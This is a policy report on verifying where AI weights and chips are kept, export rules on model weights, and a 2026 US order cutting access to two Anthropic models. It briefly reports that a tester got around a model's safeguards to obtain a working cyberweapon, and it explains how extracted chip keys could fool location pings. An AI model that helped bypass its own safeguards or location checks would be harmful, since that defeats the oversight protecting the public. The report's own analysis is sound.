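Some early tests were for customers who wanted more copies of their files, not fewer. In *Do You Know Where Your Cloud Files Are?*, Benson, Dowsley and Shacham (2011) consider users of services such as Amazon's S3 who want their files to survive a flood or a power cut. Earlier tests could show that a provider still had a file, but not that it kept copies in more than one data centre. Peterson, Gondree and Beverly focused more on laws about where data is kept. In *A Position Paper on Data Sovereignty*, they proposed tying proof that stored data is authentic to proof of its location. Gondree and Peterson developed the idea in *Geolocation of Data in the Cloud* (2013).

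A timed proof of storage for the hospital's patient register could work like this:

1. Before uploading the register, the hospital splits it into numbered blocks and uses a secret key to calculate a short tag for each block. It uploads the tags with the file and keeps the key.
2. Later, a computer that the hospital trusts, close to the data centre, picks some block numbers at random, sends them to the provider and starts a clock.
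3. The provider sends back those blocks and their tags.
4. The computer stops the clock and uses the key to check that the tags match the blocks.

The random choice prevents the provider from keeping only the blocks it expects the hospital to ask for. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is missing, the chance that *c* random requests include at least one missing block is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*c*. With 1% of the register missing, 460 requests would reveal the gap 99% of the time.

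The clock limits how far away the blocks can be. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If *v* is that speed, *t* the time for the round trip and *p* the time the provider spends finding the blocks, the distance *d* to the copy satisfies

*d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *p*)/2

The formula divides by two because the signal has to go there and back. Suppose the computer is in Frankfurt, the reply takes 5 milliseconds and *p* is 0. The copy is then at most 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 km away. That rules out Virginia, which is about 6,500 km away. Even if a server in Frankfurt secretly fetched the blocks from there, the reply would take at least 65 milliseconds. But Paris and Prague are also within 500 km of Frankfurt, and so is Zurich, which is outside the EU. A reply in 5 milliseconds therefore doesn't prove that the copy is in Germany,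 or even in the EU.

Real disks need some time to find a block, but setting *p* to 0 is the only safe choice. If the hospital allowed 4 milliseconds for a slow disk, the formula would put the copy within 100 km, but a provider with a fast disk that needed only 0.1 milliseconds could keep the register 490 km away and still pass.

The speed is also an assumption. Microwave links carry signals through the air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, which would extend the limit to 750 km and put London within it. Congestion can only make a copy look further away than it is, so the hospital should repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

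A second computer can narrow the area. If one in Berlin got a reply within 6 milliseconds, the copy would be within 600 km of Berlin, which excludes Zurich. This works only if the same copy answered both computers. A provider with one copy in Zurich and another in Poznań could reply to both in time without keeping anything in Germany.

The method did better in experiments than these limits suggest. Benson and colleagues correctly identified which site of Amazon's caching network was serving files to test computers across the continental United States. Gondree and Peterson narrowed the location of the data on most of their test machines to areas of at most 118,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than Bulgaria. For data in S3, the areas were at most 12,000 square kilometres, small enough to identify the American state or the cloud region. By comparison, a circle with a radius of 500 km covers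 about 785,000 square kilometres.

They got these smaller areas by first measuring how delay relates to distance on ordinary internet routes, which are indirect and much slower than a straight fibre. This is a reasonable way to catch a provider that has put a file in the wrong region by mistake. But a provider determined to cheat could use a faster private line, and then the only reliable bound on distance would be the physical limit on signal speed.

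NIST (2016), the American standards agency, proposed using a tamper-resistant component in each cloud server to protect a record of the server's location, so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. The method needs no clock, but someone has to enter the correct location at the start, and the record doesn't update if somebody moves the server.

Another difficulty with AI weights is that whoever calculates the tags needs the real file. If a government let the developer calculate them, the developer could tag an old model instead and pass every test with it.

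### Looking for copies elsewhere

A company that has sent a file abroad by mistake may want to prove that it has deleted the copy there. In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a proof of erasure for small devices such as sensors. If a device has one gigabyte of memory, the verifier sends it one gigabyte of random numbers, then asks for a calculation that requires all of them. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so the device has no room left for whatever it held before.

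The proof depends on knowing how much memory the device has and on preventing it from using another machine. A cloud provider can store the random numbers on a practically unlimited number of disks, so the method would prove nothing about a provider as a whole. It could work on a single server if an inspector disconnected it from the network and opened it to count the disks.

Companies more often delete encrypted data by destroying the key. This makes every encrypted copy useless at once, including copies the company has forgotten. It doesn't help if someone has kept another copy of the key or has already saved the data in readable form, and the customer usually has to trust the provider that neither has happened. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam showed in 2020 that the holder of an encrypted message could prove its deletion if the message were encoded in quantum states, which, unlike data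 on ordinary disks, nobody can copy.

No search can cover every disk in the world, so evidence that no other copies exist has to come from the file's history. A developer would have a good case if it could account for every machine that ever held the weights and everyone who could read them. But the record must be complete from the day training finished, because even perfect security since then can't rule out a copy made during a gap of one afternoon two years ago.

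Access logs supply part of this history by recording who read the file and when. They are less useful for a model than for an archive, because a server reads all the weights whenever it starts running the model, and a theft can begin with a read that looks the same in the log. Records of outgoing traffic may be more revealing. Sending a terabyte of weights at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, so a developer that limits its outgoing traffic has time to notice. Those records would not show an employee carrying out a copy on a disk. Logs are also reliable only if the administrators cannot edit them, so somebody else should keep them.

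Auditors compare a company's logs with its contracts, its backup schedules and what its staff tell them. They are good at finding forgotten copies, such as one an engineer made for a test, and these are probably much more common than secret copies. But auditors mostly see the systems that the company shows them.

An on-site inspector can check whether the company described its building truthfully and look for machines missing from its list. The visit must be unannounced, or the company can move the machines first. An inspector who finds an encrypted disk can't tell whether it contains a model. Even a readable copy might escape an automated search, because a thief could change each weight slightly. The model would work almost as well, but the file would no longer match the original.

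Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so copying is harder to detect than diverting uranium. Nuclear inspectors measure how much uranium enters and leaves a plant, and if somebody diverts some, the amounts no longer add up.

### Tracking the chips instead

An AI chip, like a piece of uranium, can only be in one place at a time, so proof that a particular chip is in Frankfurt is also proof that it is nowhere else. Running a large model for many users takes many chips, which is why some American policymakers hope to control the use of AI by tracking hardware.

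The immediate aim of verifying chip locations is to stop smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but by one estimate smugglers brought more than 450,000 into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has very few people to track it, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

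The smuggling estimate appears in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise and two colleagues compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which can use satellites, network connections or the timing of signals. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals, or pings, passed. In the more than 10 million scenarios they then simulated, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

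A ping test uses the same formula as a timed proof of storage. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. The chip doesn't have to look anything up, so the processing time is short and fairly predictable.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department could choose pings, but it could also accept "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that the text does not require these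 audits to be unannounced.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but as of 4 December it had not. Faisal describes it as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text offers that choice, the department could accept inventory software instead of location tracking, though the CSET researchers found such software insecure.

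Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, belongs to an industry association that in March called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, remembers Nvidia's staff being more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) quotes him summarising their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia's staff put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to questions about it.

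Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as software for customers to monitor their chips across data centres, and confirmed that it could indicate which country a chip is in. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are newer cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to Faisal, the software can track chips for US government audits. Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

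Someone in China who buys smuggled chips will not install the software and can keep the chips from responding to pings. A missing response is useful evidence only if somebody knows which chips should respond. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore recommends combining pings with a central registry of chips.

### Objections to tracking

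Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, because it would take vast infrastructure and close international cooperation. The Institute's report argues instead that software alone could track chips fairly cheaply in the near future. It considers pings precise enough for export controls, though much less precise than satellite positioning.

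In most places, a chip's response time can show that it is not in China. A chip that answers a server in Dubai within 5 milliseconds, for example, cannot be in China. This is harder to show in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to answer a server in the city within 1.4 milliseconds to prove that it was not across the border, so inspectors would probably have to visit some sites near borders.

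Smugglers may also tamper with the chips. Location checks based on signal delay are harder to fake than satellite signals, because no signal can travel from Shenzhen to Singapore faster than light. But if a smuggler extracted the secret key from a chip in Shenzhen, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer in the chip's place. The TEE.fail attack on protected servers showed that extracting keys can be cheap. Feldgoise replies that tracking makes smuggling more expensive and gives investigators leads, though nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. That seems right, because a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to pay for key extraction on a much larger scale than a research project does, and some smugglers would pay.

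Foreign customers may worry more about privacy, or about the American government having a permanent connection to their hardware. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether such controls would make the world trust American technology less. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill, replies that pings don't enable government surveillance. This is convincing for a simple ping, because the server records only which chip answered and how quickly, not what work the chip is doing. It is less convincing for software like Fleet Intelligence, which also monitors the chips' performance, because a customer might reasonably ask who else sees that data.

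### What a chip's location reveals about weights

Even if a government knew where every advanced chip was, it would not know whose model each one was running. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American-made infrastructure already helps Chinese models spread. Attestation, a signed statement of which program a chip is running, could provide some of the missing information. Combined with a ping, it could show that an approved model was running in an approved country, though the same weights might also be running elsewhere.

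Storing weights takes no AI chips, so a stolen copy can stay on an ordinary disk for years where no ping will find it. Running the model does take chips, but not many. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. That is a tiny number compared with 450,000 smuggled chips. Even very good tracking would be unlikely to stop a government or a well-funded criminal group from running a stolen model, but it could limit how many copies they ran at once.

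## Rules and proposals on where model weights may be kept

Nobody can prove that a model has no secret copies, so a government that wants to keep the model from its enemies has to control who receives a copy. The most detailed attempt so far is the American AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. The Trump administration never enforced it and has since removed the rule's control on weights. But anyone writing a similar rule would have to decide, as its drafters did, which weights to confine, what counts as an approved place and what to do about models trained abroad.

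### Which weights the Diffusion Rule covered

The Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the American list of export-controlled items, for the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single calculations). If an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one chip would need about 7,900 years to reach that threshold, and 30,000 chips would need about three months.

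The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used computation as a rough measure of a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures if any appeared. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total, but preparing the data did not. BIS did not restrict smaller models because companies had already stored their weights all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

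The threshold could also rise. The entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. If matching that model took 5 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would not be controlled. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. The open model could come from any publisher, so a Chinese company could have exempted some American models from the control by publishing a strong open model.

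Open-weight models were exempt. BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, since small companies and independent safety researchers depend on them, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company could fine-tune an open model and keep the result private without losing the exemption, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the rising threshold if that was higher.

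The rule also covered weights that no American had produced. Under an older principle of US export law, US controls can cover a product made abroad if its maker used American technology. BIS applied this principle to AI by treating a data centre as a factory and its chips as the machinery. A French developer that trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to sell a copy of the weights to a Brazilian company. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on other chips would not have removed that requirement.

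BIS also warned American cloud companies about weights leaving the United States. For example, the American subsidiary of an Indian group might train a large model in Virginia and then send the weights to its parent. The cloud company was supposed to ask about the customer's plans, and risked aiding a violation if it didn't.

### Approved companies and approved countries

By default, anyone needed a licence to send these weights abroad, even to Canada, or to pass them from one company to another within a foreign country. A licence exception removed most of this burden for companies based in the United States or 18 listed countries and territories. The list included Germany, France, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but only ten of the EU's 27 members.

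The binding text of the rule in BIS (2025) put more weight on where a company had its headquarters than on where it stored the model weights. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country could keep the weights almost anywhere if the building met certain security conditions. The only places excluded were Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. A German company could therefore have stored the weights in Mumbai without a licence, while an Indian company would have needed one to store them in Frankfurt.

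American law normally counts the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Under the rule, BIS similarly waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a listed country. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American developer could have worked with the weights in California without a licence.

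Law firms' summaries disagree about how BIS would have decided applications for licences. The confusion comes from the rule itself, which describes the policy in three ways:

- One passage of the official explanation says that BIS will presume denial for every application involving these weights.
- The next page says that it will presume denial for destinations outside the list and approval for those on it.
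- The regulation presumes denial for end users with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside the list, and doesn't mention a presumption for anyone else.

The third version is the best guide because the regulation is the binding part. If the German subsidiary of an Indian company had applied, for example, the second version would have favoured its application because the weights were going to Germany, but the third would have counted against it because the parent company was Indian.

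### Security conditions for storage abroad

Companies that used the exception had until January 2026 to store the weights in buildings that met security conditions. The data centre had to meet the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards patrolling day and night or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. Former employees of an embargoed country's government, army or intelligence services could not enter without an escort.

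The most technical conditions concerned copying over the network. The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave through each interface. Any interface fast enough to leak the whole model within six months could offer only narrow functions, such as answering questions. For a one-terabyte model, that speed is about 63 kilobytes a second (10^12 bytes divided by 15.8 million seconds). A service with many customers easily exceeds that speed, so customers could have sent questions to the model but not had general access to the machines that held it.

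These conditions would have made theft harder but done less to reveal copies that a company didn't mention. Companies that used the exception had to report large chip orders to BIS. Some data-centre operators also had to explain how they would verify that their chips had stayed in the approved country, and BIS suggested ping times as evidence. For weights, the exception required companies to keep records, but not to report where each copy was.

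### Why BIS regulated storage and left APIs alone

Developers train their models to refuse some dangerous requests, such as those for help making a biological weapon. Someone who has the weights can remove these safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot take the model back. BIS also worried that a single theft could spread copies worldwide. With an API, the developer can refuse a request, record it and close the customer's account.

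The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore chose to regulate the physical location of weights and large groups of chips. The rule placed no new restrictions on apps and APIs, so people everywhere could still use even the most advanced models through them. BIS also hoped for time to study the risks of each generation of models before the weights spread more widely.

This argument is good for theft, the harm that an API prevents best, but weaker for misuse, because a customer can do damage before the developer notices. It also depends on the developer keeping its safeguards in place and monitoring its customers, and the Diffusion Rule did not require developers to do either for API customers.

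### How the rule ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The announcement did not repeal the Diffusion Rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's watchdog agency, found that the rule was still legally in force and that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS had already sent a replacement for the Diffusion Rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrawn it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal regulation.

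The repeal came in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, but keeps the worldwide reach over advanced chips made with American technology. The rule mainly concerns remote access to chips, and BIS (2026) did not mention weights when announcing it.

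BIS never enforced the control on weights during the 22 months it was law, so nobody knows from experience whether it would have prevented a theft, how many licences BIS would have refused, or what compliance would have cost.

### What limits the location of weights in December 2026

The American export list no longer has a specific entry for model weights. An American developer can therefore keep a frontier model's weights in Warsaw or São Paulo without the special licence that the former entry, 4E091, required. General export rules still apply, including those on embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and weapons programmes, but they may allow some transfers to ordinary companies in China. In practice, developers keep their weights close because the weights are their most valuable trade secret.

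A narrower American condition applies to chips sold to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, exporters can apply to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 there, and BIS decides case by case. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't pass on weights trained on them to end users not listed in the application, or do so without BIS's authorisation. The condition restricts who receives the weights but not which country they are kept in, and BIS would have great difficulty checking compliance.

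A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, would ban exports of AI technology to China, presumably including model weights. It will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it. The Chip Security Act, which is much more likely to pass, would require tracking of chips but not models.

**The Gulf.** The Diffusion Rule left the Gulf states off its list, so BIS would have presumed against licensing the export of frontier weights to an Emirati company. But according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a July 2026 rule has since let the Emirati government, approved local companies and certain American AI companies receive advanced chips in the Emirates without a licence. Two of the approved companies are based in the Emirates and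 must become American companies by April 2027 or apply to keep their status.

As BIS explains it, the Emirati rule sets conditions on who can have the chips but not on where weights are kept, though a company's own approval may limit what it can receive. The Commerce Department took a similar approach in November 2025, when it approved chips for Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the Emirates, subject to security and reporting conditions. Whether a copy of an American frontier model goes to Abu Dhabi therefore depends mostly on the contract between its developer and the data centre, which may well be strict because the developer has more to lose from a theft than the host.

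**China** is now closer than the United States to having a rule like 4E091. Its catalogue of controlled technologies has restricted exports of some recommendation algorithms since 2020, which complicated the sale of TikTok. On 16 October 2026 the government published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and require permission to export the other 26.

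Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The restricted group could include models with at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) or with certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

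The Chinese draft distinguishes between having a model and using it, as the American rule did. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers models that contain restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but excludes access through APIs. A Chinese developer could let a German hospital use a model hosted in Beijing through an API without permission, but might need permission to install the same model in Frankfurt.

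The Chinese authorities, unlike the Americans, also supervise the release of open-weight models. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. This suggests the government wants a say over these releases but doesn't intend to stop them altogether.

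The two governments also measured models differently. An inspector with the model file can count its parameters but can't easily tell how much computation went into training it. But a developer could avoid a size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and training it for longer. The Chinese draft partly addresses this by also testing a model's abilities, though that test will be harder to apply.

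Elsewhere, the main duties are to keep weights secure rather than to keep them in a particular country. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the equipment that holds them from attack, but does not specify which country they must be in. California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

### Proposals for international limits

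*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries whose regulation of AI meets agreed standards. National regulators would still supervise companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries. Certification might depend on adopting both bans, so each new member would increase the pressure on countries outside.

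The plan is based partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which puts pressure on countries with weak rules against money laundering. Certified countries would be a natural choice for storing weights, but the plan works mainly through trade in products and chips. It also covers only civilian AI, so an army could keep a model outside the system.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is more concerned with military rivalry. It predicts that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, at first covertly and in the extreme case by attacking data centres. It proposes that states rely on this threat as a deterrent, much as nuclear powers rely on the threat of retaliation. It also calls for governments to track advanced chips and help developers protect their weights, to keep both away from terrorists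 and other rogue groups.

Sabotage would work best against a project concentrated in a few known places. If a state had copies of the weights in 20 countries, destroying one data centre would interrupt its work but not remove the model. The plan would therefore work better if weights were kept in few places, even though it doesn't call for restricting them to approved countries.

The strictest of the three proposals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead the treaty. It would ban training with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, and monitor training above 10^22.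 It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

At the same assumed rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so small undeclared groups of chips are not much use for training. But such a group can still run a very large model, so the agreement would do much more to prevent new frontier models than to stop people from running copies of existing ones.

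| Rule or proposal | What it mainly regulates | Does it need an exclusive-storage rule for weights? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Closed frontier weights and advanced chips | Yes, with approved companies as well as approved countries |
| China's 2026 draft | Export of the most advanced models and related technology | Yes for prohibited technology, while restricted models could leave with permission |
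| Jurisdictional certification | Trade in AI products and chips with uncertified countries | No, though members could add one |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Chips, theft of weights and rivals' largest projects | Not by country, but no copy may reach a rogue group |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training and chips | No, for its main limits |

### The case for confining weights

The best argument for confinement is that each extra storage site gives a thief another chance to steal the weights. If each site has a 1% chance of a theft in a year, and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft among *n* sites that year is 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 5% for five sites and 26% for 30. One theft is enough to defeat confinement, because the thief can make more copies.

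The calculation supports a limit on the number of sites, which is not quite the same as a limit on countries, since thirty data centres in Texas could be riskier than two in Norway. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. The country makes little difference to a hacker, but it matters when the threat is a government that can send soldiers into the building or pressure the staff.

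Supporters also want governments to be able to oversee the most capable models. An American inspector can enter a data centre in Virginia but needs another government's permission to enter one in Abu Dhabi. Keeping weights in the country is not always necessary for oversight, because a court can order an American developer to produce what it controls abroad. It helps more when a foreign company would otherwise have its own copy, which it could alter or put to a new use without telling the developer or any American regulator.

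A third aim is to be able to shut a model down. If a model proved much more dangerous than its developer thought, a government might want to stop every copy within hours. It could do that if all the copies were in data centres under its own law, but if they were spread across ten countries, ten governments would have to agree. This is a strong reason for confinement, but the rule would need to be in place before anyone discovered the danger, and a single secret copy would defeat it.

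### Objections and replies

Allied governments object that if the American government can shut down a dangerous model, it can also cut off foreign customers. A German hospital that can use a model only through servers in Virginia depends on the American government as well as the developer for access. BIS's exception let companies from some allied countries have their own copies, but it did not cover Polish or Portuguese companies. They would have needed licences that BIS presumed it would refuse, even though an American or German company could have stored the weights in Warsaw. BIS could also change the list of eligible countries by regulation, so no country could be sure of staying on it.

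Confining weights to certain countries also costs money. The Diffusion Rule required dedicated machines, outside assessors and guarded buildings, and a developer limited to a few countries might not find enough chips or electricity there. BIS expected the whole rule to add only about 800 filings, but that estimate covers only paperwork. Distance is a smaller problem for most uses, because a user in Frankfurt would hardly notice the delay from a round trip to Virginia when the answer takes several seconds. A developer of a frontier model should probably pay for most of this security even if no rule requires it.

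Confining the most capable models to a few countries may also concentrate power, because it gives those countries and the companies already established there an advantage over everyone else. Defenders can reply that developers keep the weights of these models private without any law, so a storage rule deprives others of little. But a rule like 4E091 also stops developers who want to sell copies abroad, and it gives one government a veto over models that foreigners trained themselves. Countries could share that veto more fairly through an international body, if the United States and China were willing to give it up.

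Americans may also object to such limits on free speech grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because they are long lists of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, though researchers publish them so that others can study and improve a model.

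BIS largely avoided this objection by exempting published weights. Oddly, this meant that a developer needed a licence to send a closed frontier model to one hospital in Brazil, but not to publish the same weights for the whole world to download. BIS relied on commercial self-interest to prevent that, since a company that has spent heavily on a model seldom wants to give it away. Banning publication would confine weights much more effectively, but would be much harder to defend in an American court.

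## Using a model or its chips from abroad

A developer can obey the strictest rule on where weights are stored and still sell the use of its model worldwide. Even if the weights never leave Virginia, a programmer in São Paulo can pay for full access through an API. She could ask the model to find security flaws in a bank's software and get a list within a minute, whether she works for the bank or for people who plan to rob it.

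The rule helps prevent theft, since there is no copy in Brazil to steal. The American government can also have the model shut down quickly, because every copy is under American law, and it can demand the developer's records of what the programmer asked. But if the government wanted to keep the model's abilities from certain people, the rule doesn't help, because the programmer can still use every ability that the developer's safeguards allow.

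A government that cares about who can use a model's abilities has to control access as well as storage. The United States tried to control access twice in 2026, with a June order about two models and a November rule about chips.

### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

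The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a partner that both sides trusted had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon. Press reports named the partner as Amazon. Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and had acted only when the company refused. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about these vulnerabilities before the release and that other public models shared them.

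The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. That is odd if the government was worried about the abilities themselves, but it would make sense if only Fable's safeguards had failed.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government. Its developers in Canada had lost access, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company asked a federal court in Washington to annul the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime, according to *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. Anthropic did not join the suit and publicly thanked the government for working with it.

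The government partly eased the directive later that month and lifted it on June 30, after 18 days. That gave Legion most of what it wanted and left a judge with little reason to decide whether the order had been legal.

One letter to one company stopped two models worldwide within hours, which would have been much harder if customers in ten countries had had their own copies. The episode also confirmed allied governments' fears about depending on servers in Virginia. A German hospital that used Fable to summarise patient records would have lost access late on a Friday night, without warning and through no fault of its own.

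The restriction failed as a way to exclude foreigners while still serving Americans. A cloud provider can usually estimate which country a request comes from, but an internet address does not reveal the user's nationality. Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship or residence status of every user, including those who reach its models through another company's software. A rule based on nationality is therefore much harder to apply to a model than one based on location.

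### Is access to a model an export?

The order was an "is informed" letter. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, uses these letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, and it doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg published this one on 16 June.

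To defend the order in court, the Commerce Department would have needed three premises:

1. US export rules control the two models.
2. Answering a customer's prompts releases the model to that customer or, if the customer is abroad, sends it there.
3. Releasing or sending a controlled item to a foreigner is an export.

The law on deemed exports supports the last of these, except when the foreigner is a permanent resident of the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Congress appears to have accepted BIS's power to define exports in this way.

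It is less clear that the rules controlled the models. The regulation cited in the letter covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order also excluded Canadians, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, which seems a better fit for a new AI model. The export list's entry for model weights, 4E091, was formally still in force in June, but BIS had promised not to enforce it, and it covered only the weights.

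Anthropic could have invoked an exemption for widely available software. That would have been awkward to combine with the best argument against the order, which is that customers never receive the software.

Most of the legal argument is about whether answering prompts releases a model. The programmer in São Paulo sends text and gets text back, but never sees the weights, the design or the code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it said that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily release the technology in it, and that potential access does not either, because the technology has to be revealed. Harvard Law Review concludes that calling her exchange with the model a release would be a considerable stretch.

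BIS has also long treated cloud computing as a service that its rules do not cover. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Under a series of such opinions, a company that lets a foreigner use software on its American server is not exporting anything, as long as the foreigner can't download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. An ordinary API customer seems to meet these conditions.

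In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover remote use. The Commerce Department could reply that Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power the government already has, as many lawyers think it did with the CLOUD Act, so the vote is only modest evidence.

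The department's argument is stronger if it is based on the model's answers instead of the model itself. Export rules define technology as information necessary for, among other things, developing or using a controlled item. If the programmer asked for help with a controlled hacking tool and the model gave it, the answer might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would certainly have released it to her. But this argument supports requiring a licence only for answers of that kind, and the order covered everything, including summaries of patient records.

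To justify a complete ban on the grounds that the model could give dangerous answers, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them, which was the point in dispute. Harvard Law Review also objects that access to answers the model has not yet given is only potential access.

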